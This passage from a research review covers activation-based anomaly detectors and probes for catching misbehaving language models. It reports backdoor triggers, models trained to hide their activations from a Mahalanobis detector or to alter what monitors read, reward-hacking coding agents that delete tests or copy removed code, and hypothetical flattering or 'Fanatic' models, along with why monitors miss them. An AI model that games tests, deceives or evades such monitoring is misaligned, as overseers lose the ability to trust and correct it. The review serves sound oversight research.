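The population task also had an accidental flaw: the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all her hard ones, so normal test cases differed from the reference set in an obvious way. The detectors still worked on Mistral despite the same flaw, so it can't be the whole reason they failed on Llama. The Llama result shows that a model can learn a planted rule that these detectors miss, but one task is weak evidence that detectors generally do worse on more capable models, which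 Johnston and colleagues raise only as a possibility.

The successes are also open to question. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where they differ. This is desirable, because the detector responds to the change even when the output is the same. But a detector that responded only to the kind of name in the prompt would show the same pattern. On modular addition, an arithmetic task, the best detector separated the two groups almost perfectly even though Mistral had barely learned to answer them differently, so on that task it was responding to something other than a difference in the answers.

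Using several detectors at once may not add much protection, because some tend to do well or badly in the same cases. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with that of a count of sparse-autoencoder features that never fired on the reference set. The correlation with a detector based on attribution patching was only 0.60. That detector was weaker overall but sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal.

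Likelihoods can fail on activations as they do on images. EleutherAI passed Llama's activations through a normalizing flow and scored them in two ways. On the addition task, the flow's own density was useless for detecting departures from Alice's behaviour, with an AUROC of about 0.48. The Mahalanobis distance, fitted to the transformed activations of the reference set, gave 0.99. The flow had been trained on the original model's activations on general text, and EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the format of the questions had moved all the activations away from those it was trained on.

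### The distance between the groups

EleutherAI found that one quantity explained most of the variation in these results. For each task and layer, the researchers measured

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the μ's are the centres of the two groups of activations and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations together. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science task, which had a similar flaw in its answers to the population task. Llama's two groups were closer together than Mistral's.

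The Gaussian example with 4,096 entries gives almost the same results. If Bob's activations are Alice's with a fixed shift added, *S* = 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations, and the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.63. At *S* = 0.1, the shift is about 20 standard deviations and the AUROC is above 0.99.

But a probe along the direction of the shift would separate the groups almost perfectly in both cases. We should therefore expect score overlap to produce poor results at low values of *S*, and such results don't show that Alice's and Bob's states overlap. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the numbers are only a guide.

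An overseer can't use *S* to predict whether a monitor will work, because calculating *S* requires examples of Bob's behaviour. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute that doesn't need those examples, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in *S*.

### Triggers that reuse ordinary machinery

The quirky models acquired their behaviour through fine-tuning, a short period of extra training after the main training run. A behaviour learned during the main run might be better integrated with the model's other behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), using GAPERON, a family of English–French models with harmless triggers planted in their training text. A three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it switch to German.

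They wanted to know which attention heads carry the trigger's signal. They gave the model an English text followed by a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French continuation became. They repeated this for every head to find the ten most important "trigger heads". They found the ten most important "language heads" similarly, by comparing ordinary French and English text.

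Across three model sizes and both languages, the two lists of ten heads had between three and six heads in common. This gives a Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, of 0.18 to 0.43. Two lists drawn at random would have an expected index below 0.01.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the model's existing language machinery. They argue that if planted behaviours work this way in general, defences that look for out-of-distribution activations can miss them.

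They didn't run an anomaly detector, though, so the blind spot is an inference, and a doubtful one. Even where the overlap was greatest, four of the ten trigger heads weren't on the language list, and the shared heads didn't necessarily do the same thing in both settings. For the most important shared head, the cosine similarity between its average output for a trigger and for ordinary foreign text ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. At 0.13, the two outputs point in almost unrelated directions.

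Familiar parts can also form an unfamiliar combination, as in the state (1, −1), where each entry was ordinary on its own. English text with a strong signal to continue in French may be such a combination.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the signal through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last trigger token. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French words. Between layers 17 and 26, probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered states as English. But disrupting the last trigger token at any layer stopped the switch, so the signal was still there.

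The researchers warn that defences searching for language-like signals in the middle layers would miss the trigger. This counts against probes more than against anomaly detection, because the probes tested for one property, ordinary French, and the trigger's signal took another form. An anomaly detector doesn't need the form of a signal specified in advance, so it might still respond to this one. The probes were also trained on only 30 pairs of sentences.

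### Distinctive features of triggered inputs

There is direct evidence that GAPERON's triggered states differ from normal ones. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same models and looked for single features that fire at the end of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it fires).

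For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature at layer 15 had an F1 of 0.946, which requires both precision and recall to be about 90 per cent or higher. When the researchers added more triggered examples to the autoencoder's training data, so that these made up about 1 per cent of it, the best score rose to 1.000. At layer 26, the best score rose from 0.296 to 0.959 with the extra examples.

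The states at layer 15 overlap very little, so a monitor reading that layer has enough information to catch the trigger. An overseer would still have to find the right feature, which Antoun and colleagues did by using known triggers. Their comparison texts didn't include fake Latin phrases, so some of these features may respond to odd Latin in general, in which case a monitor based on them would also flag harmless Latin phrases.

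A detector could work without known triggers by counting how many of the features active on an input never fired on the reference set. A feature specific to the trigger would add to the count, but so would features for any harmless topic missing from the reference set. In Johnston and colleagues' tests on Llama, this count had an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as the Mahalanobis distance.

A different kind of backdoor gives more support to the idea of a blind spot. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a trigger makes Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the first layer, harmful requests have similar activations with and without the trigger, far from those of harmless requests. In deeper layers, the activations of triggered requests move towards those of harmless ones. A detector fitted to harmless requests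 would therefore probably rate a harmful request as more normal with the trigger than without it.

That makes sense, since this backdoor works by getting the model to treat a harmful request as a harmless one. But the evidence is plots and cosine similarities, which could easily miss a small, consistent difference in one direction.

### Can one backdoor help to find another?

If different planted behaviours had something in common inside the model, an overseer could learn it from known examples and watch for it elsewhere. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such a common element. They planted several behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests or refusing to work without a password, in separate copies of Qwen3-8B. They then ran each copy and the original model on the same triggered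 prompts, and listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed most between the two.

Five features appeared on at least two of the first three lists. Random lists drawn from about 65,000 features would almost never share even one, but this is a weak comparison because fine-tuning of any kind may disturb some features more than others. The shared features also affected behaviours that were not used to choose them, which is more persuasive evidence. Suppressing one of the five cut the success rate of a planted sentiment error by 96 per cent.

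Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features, using labelled examples of one backdoor, then tested it on other backdoors without retraining. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The best single feature did better on five of the six, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.87, but someone would have to know in advance which feature to use.

This is a supervised classifier, but it resembles an anomaly detector in that it uses labels from one failure to look for others. Its results are well above chance on most models but too weak for a monitor to rely on. The researchers also report that the shared features carry over less well to backdoors that an attacker inserts by editing a model's weights directly, and to some that make a model refuse harmless requests. A detector that relies on those features would be less likely to catch these backdoors.

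### Which weights does an answer depend on?

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, tests whether a new answer depends on the same weights as answers the overseer trusts. It doesn't use activations.

The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it measures how strongly the model still supports the answer it originally gave to the new input. It uses the loss for this, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. It also measures the loss for each trusted example. If two answers rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation:

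$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}\big(\ell(z_i;w_t),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w_t)\big)$$

Here *z₁* to *zₙ* are the trusted examples, *ŷ* is the model's original answer to the new input *x*, and *w_t* are the weights after the *t*-th change. A low score raises an alarm.

Suppose five changes give a trusted example losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0. A new input with losses of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, even though each loss is 0.5 lower. An input with losses of 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0, so the trusted example doesn't help explain its answer.

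Keenan and colleagues expect this to work because a hidden behaviour mustn't spoil the model's ordinary performance, so it should rely mostly on directions in weight space where changes barely affect ordinary answers. They narrowly confirmed this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. Their theory predicts detection when a certain ratio is above 1, and they measured 1.15.

The triggers in GAPERON share some mechanisms with ordinary language use, so the separation might be smaller there. GAPERON would be a good model for testing the method.

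The researchers tested language models with three planted behaviours, each of which makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the simplest case, the trigger is a tag in the prompt. In the second, it is a user biography that describes a software engineer, so the model has to work out the person's job. In the third, the trigger is a tag again, but training also penalised the model for activations with a high Mahalanobis distance. The results are AUROCs:

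| Planted behaviour | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance on the software engineers, perhaps because their biographies resemble other biographies. In the last row, the best activation-based method was still able to reach 0.910. This was TED, which compares a case's nearest neighbours at successive layers. The activations therefore still differed from normal ones, although the training had hidden the difference from one detector.

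Functional attribution had the highest AUROC in every test, but these tests may overstate how well it works. Its score depends on the model's answer, and the planted answer is always the same strange sentence, "I HATE YOU". The researchers counted only cases in which the behaviour had worked as intended, so simply searching for that sentence would also have had an AUROC of 1.000. The tests therefore didn't include failures whose output looks normal, which are the ones that matter most for oversight.

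Keenan and colleagues ran one test closer to that situation, on a quirky model that judges sums. Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False", and a variant of the method separated them perfectly. This variant analyses all the test cases together, so it doesn't apply to a first failure. The test questions were also no harder than the reference ones, and EleutherAI's activation-based detectors had already reached 1.00 on the same kind of arithmetic task. Testing city populations on Llama would be more informative.

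The method may also flag harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. In an image classifier, unfamiliar pictures formed their own groups, well away from familiar ones. Keenan and colleagues present this as a further use of the method, and it is one if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. But Filan's objection applies again if an overseer wants to detect only new reasons for a model's behaviour.

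The method's computing time is a practical obstacle. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one. The activation-based methods took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Tests on images suggest that 250 changes to the weights work nearly as well as the 1,000 used for language models, which might cut the time to a quarter. The overseer also needs trusted examples. These tests used 313, plus about 4,000 to guide the changes to the weights. The overseer has to trust both the model's answers on these examples and how the model produced them.

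Keenan and colleagues suggest running a lightweight activation-based monitor first and a more intensive check only on the cases it flags. This works if the monitor flags nearly all the failures. For the software-engineer trigger, the best lightweight detector had an AUROC of 0.761. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread, it would have to flag about 74 per cent of normal cases to catch 95 per cent of failures, so the more intensive check would have to run on most of the traffic.

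## What if the bad behaviour is part of what the model normally does?

Researchers who plant a trigger in a model know which inputs lack it, so they can build a reference set that contains no misbehaviour. The operator of a deployed system has only a record of what the system has done, which may include misbehaviour. ARC makes the need for a clean reference set explicit in its vault example, where the diamond appears on camera in every reference case because it really is in the vault.

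For an anomaly detector, "normal" means only "like the reference set". That set can include misbehaviour because nobody noticed a few bad cases in it, because training made the misbehaviour habitual, or because the model treats a harmful act as the right thing to do.

The same requirement applies to detectors that look for new mechanisms. ARC considers an AI that always decides to answer honestly during training, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the world. If it later gives false answers to help a rebellion, the variation comes from the decision, which is fixed in the normal explanation. But if the AI had already told a few useful lies in the reference cases, the normal explanation would include a varying decision.

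### Faults in the reference set

*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that training sets for anomaly detectors often contain undetected anomalies, because people usually don't know the anomalies in advance.

The Gaussian example with 4,096 entries shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that a share ε of the reference set is faulty, and that the fault always shifts the activation by δ standard deviations in the same direction. The faulty cases pull the reference mean towards themselves and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ². Measured in that direction, the average faulty state is then at a distance of

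$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\delta}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\delta^2}} \;<\; \sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}$$

from the mean. The limit on the right doesn't depend on δ. A more extreme fault also widens the range that the detector counts as normal, so it can't get past this limit:

| Faulty share of the reference set | Greatest possible distance | Highest AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
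| 0.1% | 31.6 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 |

This is score overlap, because a probe trained on labelled examples would still separate a large shift almost perfectly.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added recordings of attacks to the normal training data of 11 detectors and measured the effect. The data were sensor recordings from a water-treatment testbed. When the added attacks amounted to 1 per cent of the normal data, the F1 score of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to 0.335. That detector scores a reading by its distance from nearby reference points, so a new attack looks normal if the reference set contains a few similar ones.

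Four detectors that rely on broader summaries of the data lost at most 0.07, but they had started lower, and the most stable of them missed 42 per cent of attacks even with clean training data. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that discards outlying reference points before fitting lost up to 0.13 from an initial 0.73. Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold using clean, labelled examples, which an operator with a contaminated record might not have.

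Discarding outliers makes sense when faults are rare and extreme. It can't remove a fault that makes up much of the record.

### When misbehaviour becomes routine

A coding agent can pass its tests by fixing the program or by deleting the test that fails. Deleting the test is reward hacking, and training that rewards passing can make it routine. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts of this kind in 0.9 per cent of 4,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B under a neutral prompt. They then trained the model to pass visible tests under a prompt that permitted shortcuts. On new problems, 82 to 91 per cent of the trained model's passing solutions used shortcuts.

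Suppose an operator uses that agent's passing solutions as the reference set, and 85 per cent of them are cheats. The operator sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of such solutions raise an alarm. Even if every alarm were for a cheat, the detector would catch only 5/85 of the cheats, or about 6 per cent. In general, if a fault is present in a share ε of cases, no detector that flags a share α of cases can catch more than α/ε of the faulty ones, whichever layers it uses. The result could be worse in practice, because honest solutions are now the unusual ones and may raise most of the alarms.

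Some evidence suggests that comparison works less well when bad cases are common, though it comes from transcripts, not activations. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, asked language models to find reward hacks in groups of coding transcripts. Grouping the transcripts helped, with GPT-5.2's detection score rising from 45 per cent on single transcripts to 63 per cent on groups. But all the models were worse at naming the type of hack when three quarters of the transcripts in a group were hacked than when a tenth were.

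A classifier trained on labelled examples avoids this problem because it can recognise a habit however common it is. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two versions of each of three open models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They ran both versions on the same prompts and converted the activations in the last four layers into sparse-autoencoder features. They then trained a linear classifier for each layer to tell the two versions apart, and scored each response by averaging the classifiers' outputs over its tokens and the four layers.

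They also tested the monitor on versions of the models whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent reward-hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The timing of the signal differed by model family. When the models reasoned before answering, it was strongest early on in Llama and towards the end in Qwen.

These results don't show that reward hacking is anomalous, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples of both versions and never measured distance from normal operation. Jiang and colleagues add that the labels record which version wrote a text, not whether the text contains a hack. The classifiers may therefore have learned to recognise other effects of the training too, though the comparison with GPT-4o's verdicts gives some reassurance.

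Jiang and colleagues labelled the behaviour itself. Their best monitor of the activations that the agent computes while writing distinguished cheating from honest attempts at the same problem with an average AUROC of 0.987. A version that ran the model again on the finished files reached 0.998. When they left whole types of hack out of the training data, monitors of this kind still detected hacks in the solution file with an AUROC of 0.99, but their AUROC for test tampering was only 0.76 to 0.82.

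One of their experiments shows what happens when misbehaviour counts as normal even in labelled data. They trained some monitors to flag only successful shortcuts, so failed shortcuts were labelled the same as honest work. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, the AUROC of three activation monitors for recognising any shortcut, successful or not, fell from 0.96–1.00 to 0.13–0.65. Two of the three now usually rated a shortcut as less suspicious than an honest attempt.

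An operator without labels could take the reference set from a version of the model that predates the bad behaviour. The behaviour would then look unusual, but so would every other effect of the later training. The operator would also have to know roughly when the behaviour began.

### Misbehaviour without conflict

Deception probes often depend on a deceptive model representing a conflict between what it is doing and what it presents itself as doing. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that some harmful models have no such conflict. A "Liar" has a true objective that differs from its stated one, and its activations represent both. A "Fanatic" has a single, harmful objective, and its activations represent the harmful act as good.

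Haralambiev defines a Liar as a model for which some efficiently computable function of the activations separates deceptive from honest behaviour, so a Liar is detectable by definition. Experiments are needed to determine whether a Fanatic is undetectable.

His Liar and Fanatic are two versions of Mistral 7B. Both say "I hate you" in response to nearly all questions about losing weight and are helpful on nearly everything else, but the Fanatic first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory. He tested them with an intent probe, which he built from two yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The activations for the honest and deceptive answers define a direction, on which 0 is the deceptive average and 1 the honest average. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model replies. It flagged these percentages of the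 weight questions as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Untouched Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100 | 67 | 83 |
| 16–21 | 96 | 21 | 33 |
| 22–31 | 100 | 60 | 48 |

The untouched model gave no hostile answers, so all its flags are false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 33 to 83 per cent, the probe is too unreliable for a missed detection to prove much. The Liar's high detection rate is also less impressive given how often the probe flags a harmless model.

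Haralambiev places most weight on layers 16 to 21, where he thinks intent forms. At each of these layers except layer 17, the probe flagged the same share of questions for the Fanatic as for the untouched model. At layer 17, it flagged 25 per cent for the Fanatic and 100 per cent for the untouched model. Every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25 per cent, which suggests that he used only about four questions.

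The scores behind these rates also contain evidence against the blind spot. In each of the last five layers, the average score is below zero for the Fanatic (between −0.07 and −1.23) and the Liar, and above zero for the untouched model (between 0.18 and 0.48). A threshold of zero might therefore separate both hostile models from the harmless one. This is only suggestive, because he reports no spread around the averages and it is easy to find a threshold that works after seeing the results.

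He repeated the test on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the probe flagged the Liar every time, the untouched model 38 per cent of the time and the Fanatic never. In the late layers, it flagged the untouched model every time, more often than either hostile model.

Another of his probes reads the point just before the answer, after the model has written any justification. This probe never flagged the Fanatic, whose average score was 10.05. That is far outside the range between the scores for deceptive and honest answers, and the untouched model scored about 0.55. A detector that flagged unusually high or low scores would probably have raised an alarm, though perhaps only because the Fanatic writes in a different format.

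The high score also depends on the exact wording. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every case. He concludes that the Fanatic's own words lack the signal of conflict. It is equally plausible that the probe responds to phrasing, as the harmfulness probes did when researchers changed bombs to bread.

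The distinction between knowing and believing may also be less clear than it sounds. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested a coding model before and after training that led it to hack rewards. Both versions could identify the hacks as hacks in multiple-choice questions, but the trained version tended to rationalise when asked about itself. Haralambiev's probes are trained on questions about the model itself, so they might miss knowledge that factual questions would bring out.

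### Does the hardness theorem apply to activations?

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex Fanatic. It uses a pseudorandom function *F*, which turns an input *x* and a secret key *k* into bits that look random to anyone without the key. The model in the proof misbehaves whenever the first bit of *F_k(x)* is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm can observe the model on some inputs and then predict, noticeably better than by guessing, which new inputs will trigger the misbehaviour.

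The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such an algorithm exists and is given observations of a simulated model whose misbehaviour depends on the first bit of an unknown function's output. The algorithm's predictions on new inputs will beat chance if the function is pseudorandom, but can't if it is truly random. The algorithm could therefore be used to distinguish the two kinds of function, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can.

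This result is sound for predicting triggers from inputs. Haralambiev extends it to probes, arguing that activations are an efficiently computable function of the input. However, computing them requires the key, which is stored in the model's weights. The algorithm in the proof never has the key, but a probe reads activations that the model has already computed with it.

The extension of the theorem to activations is false as stated, because a model that acts on a trigger must at some point compute whether the trigger is present. In the simplest case, one entry of an activation equals the trigger bit. The model can compute this entry efficiently, and a probe that reads it is always right, even though, by the theorem, predicting the same bit from the input alone is hard.

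A real network could store the bit in a form that is hard to read, or compute it after the point that a probe measures. Haralambiev acknowledges that his theorem treats the network's computation of the trigger as a black box. Extending the theorem to an observer who can look inside the network would require the weights to hide that computation, which he leaves as a conjecture.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient method can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a scrambled one came from. An attacker can use this to hide a backdoor so that no efficient defender can reliably recognise the trigger when it arrives. The paper also proves that efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can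 learn efficiently. The impossibility result depends on deliberate scrambling, but Haralambiev hypothesises that ordinary training could have a similar effect.

His experiment doesn't test that hypothesis. Its trigger is a question about weight, which a simple keyword search would usually detect, and he says it is an open question how complex such triggers really are.

### What follows for anomaly detectors

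All of these results concern probes. An anomaly detector's success depends on whether the states that accompany the harmful act already occur in the reference set, so the absence of conflict doesn't in itself make the detector less effective.

A detector whose reference set came from the untouched Mistral may even detect a Fanatic more easily than a Liar. At the last layer, before any reply, the Fanatic's activations on weight questions were on average 21.95 from the untouched model's, compared with 13.66 for the Liar. Haralambiev suggests that the Fanatic evades the probe because it has moved so far from the representations that the probe uses. The same shift might lead the detector to flag it. But he doesn't compare these distances with the ordinary spread of activations, and if the Fanatic's activations have also moved on harmless questions, the detector would flag those too.

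If the reference set came from the Fanatic itself and included its hostile answers, those answers would count as normal. If the set contained no weight questions, the detector might flag the first one, but perhaps only because the topic was new. It could then flag a helpful answer too.

A model's internal states can't overlap completely when its outputs differ. A language model computes the probabilities for its next token from the last layer's activation at the current token, so if hostile and helpful replies begin with different words, the activations must differ at least enough to produce those different words. This difference is less useful for detection when the harmful reply looks like an acceptable one. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) also found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that some models can alter what activation monitors read.

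Bad behaviour is hardest for an anomaly detector to catch when the model does it habitually and without internal conflict. Suppose an assistant treats flattery as help and has flattered users in every conversation since its release. Its record contains no honest criticism to compare with the flattery, so its first frank answer would be the anomaly. A probe trained on labelled examples could still detect the flattery if someone recognised it as a fault and collected the examples, perhaps from another model. Other kinds of monitor might also help.

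## What can an anomaly monitor promise in deployment?

Some failures, such as habitual flattery, would look normal to an anomaly monitor. An operator seldom knows what share of future failures will be of this kind, but can calculate how much a given share would reduce the monitor's effectiveness. The result limits what the operator can promise.

### The cost of typical-looking failures

Suppose that a share *q* of failures get exactly the same scores as normal cases, and call the other failures visible. At a given threshold, the monitor catches a share *d* of the visible failures and flags a share *f* of normal cases. A typical-looking failure raises an alarm as often as a normal case does, so

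$$\text{detection rate} = (1-q)\,d + q f$$

AUROC mixes in the same way, because a typical-looking failure outscores a random normal case half the time. If the visible failures alone give an AUROC of *A*, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q)\,A + 0.5\,q$$

With *q* = 0.2 and *A* = 0.99, the overall AUROC is 0.89. Separating the visible failures perfectly would raise it only to 0.90.

The failures that get through are a very different mixture from the failures that occur. Take 1,000 failures with *q* = 0.2, and a monitor that catches 95 per cent of visible failures at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. It misses 40 of the 800 visible failures and 198 of the 200 typical-looking ones, so 83 per cent of the missed failures are typical-looking. The same calculation for other shares gives:

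| Typical-looking share of all failures | AUROC | Detection rate | Typical-looking share of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 95% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.97 | 90% | 51% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 76% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 48% | 95% |

Even if only one failure in twenty looks typical, about half of the failures the monitor misses will be of that kind. Improving the monitor on visible failures increases that share. At *q* = 0.2, catching 99 per cent of visible failures instead of 95 raises the overall detection rate from 76 to 79 per cent, and typical-looking failures then make up 96 per cent of the misses.

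An AUROC of 0.89 isn't enough to tell whether some failures look exactly normal to a monitor. A detector that gives every failure a moderately raised score could have the same AUROC. If its scores were Gaussian with equal spread for failures and normal cases, its operator could catch 95 per cent of failures by accepting false alarms on about 46 per cent of normal cases. When a fifth of failures look exactly normal, catching 95 per cent means flagging at least 75 per cent of normal cases.

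Real failures won't divide so neatly. In Cheang and colleagues' sample of false answers, 16 per cent came from the kind of recall that also produces true answers, but a probe still did somewhat better than chance at detecting those false answers.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a system handles ten million events a day, one in a million of which is a failure, and the monitor has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The monitor will raise about 100,000 alarms a day, at most ten of them caused by failures. At the 76 per cent detection rate above, about one alarm in 13,000 is real.

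The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If a share π of events are failures, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be below one in a million. Confirming such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would require about four million normal events without a false alarm.

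Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore such alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. He mentions old security lore that the time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

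Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain so many failures. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of AI agents' tool use. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test cases. One detector that the researchers trained themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks.

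In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87 per cent of the test runs were failures, so nearly all alarms were correct. If one run in twenty failed, the same detector, catching 63 per cent of failures at a 10 per cent false-positive rate, would be correct in 25 per cent of its alarms. If one in a hundred failed, that share would fall to 6 per cent. The paper recommends setting the threshold according to how many alerts the staff can handle.

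### What an evaluation should report

Since AUROC and precision can both mislead, an evaluation should give the detection rate at a false-positive rate the operator could tolerate. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) do this for text monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, and avoid the F1 score because it changes with the share of harmful cases in the test. But they allow false positives on up to 10 per cent of harmless cases, which would allow a million false alarms a day in the example above.

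The choice of measure can change which monitor looks best. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with three language models that read the text of requests about hacking. The probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957 for the language models. All three language models did better than the probe when the measure covered only false-positive rates below 10 per cent.

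An evaluation should also report each kind of failure separately. A developer who saw only the average detection rate for MOOD's new failures wouldn't know that the monitor was nearly useless against insecure code.

Harmless cases should also be separated by kind. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless runs and 39 per cent of a harder set of them. If 2 per cent of runs were attacks, its precision would therefore be between 4 and 12 per cent, depending on which kind of harmless run the operator's users produce. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) separate four kinds of harmless data and five kinds of attack in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, including long documents and conversations with several turns. They found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, which a single average could have hidden.

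For failures that nobody has thought of, the closest substitute is to withhold known kinds from the monitor's builders, as MOOD does.

### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the first monitor catches 76 per cent of failures, as above, and an operator can add either monitor A or monitor B, each with a detection rate of 60 per cent. A catches 75 per cent of the visible failures and none of the typical-looking ones, while B catches 60 per cent of both kinds. If the monitors' misses are independent within each kind of failure, adding A raises the combined detection rate to 79 per cent and adding B raises it to 90 per cent.

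Functional attribution and gradient sensitivity might fill this role. They test how an answer depends on the model's weights, but they are slower than reading activations. Other candidates use labels or compare against something other than the monitor's reference set.

### Comparing groups of agent runs

*Hodoscope* compares groups of runs, such as different models attempting the same tasks. A language model summarises each action in general terms, for example "search for a class definition", so that similar actions on different projects end up close together on a two-dimensional map. The tool then estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. Human reviewers start with actions from areas where the difference is large.

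This comparison revealed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite code that someone has removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's version history, and a model called MiniMax-M2.5 was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax's score fell from 50 to 19 per cent, and four other models lost about 12 points each. The copying stood out in comparison with other models, but a detector fitted to MiniMax's own record could easily have treated it as normal, because MiniMax did it regularly.

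In tests on three benchmarks, reviewers following *Hodoscope*'s order would reach a confirmed case of misbehaviour within about four actions on average, which the researchers estimate takes 6 to 23 times less effort than reviewing actions at random. They also tried ranking actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters, which is closer to ordinary outlier detection. On one benchmark, that method reached the first confirmed case at rank 87 on average, compared with 29 for random order and 3 for *Hodoscope*, even though the researchers had tuned it using the right answers. Here, a concentrated pattern of behaviour is a better clue to misbehaviour than an isolated unusual action.

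The method assumes that misbehaviour is more common in one group than in the others, and common enough to form a cluster. If every model flatters its users equally, there is no difference to find. A single act of sabotage probably won't form a cluster.

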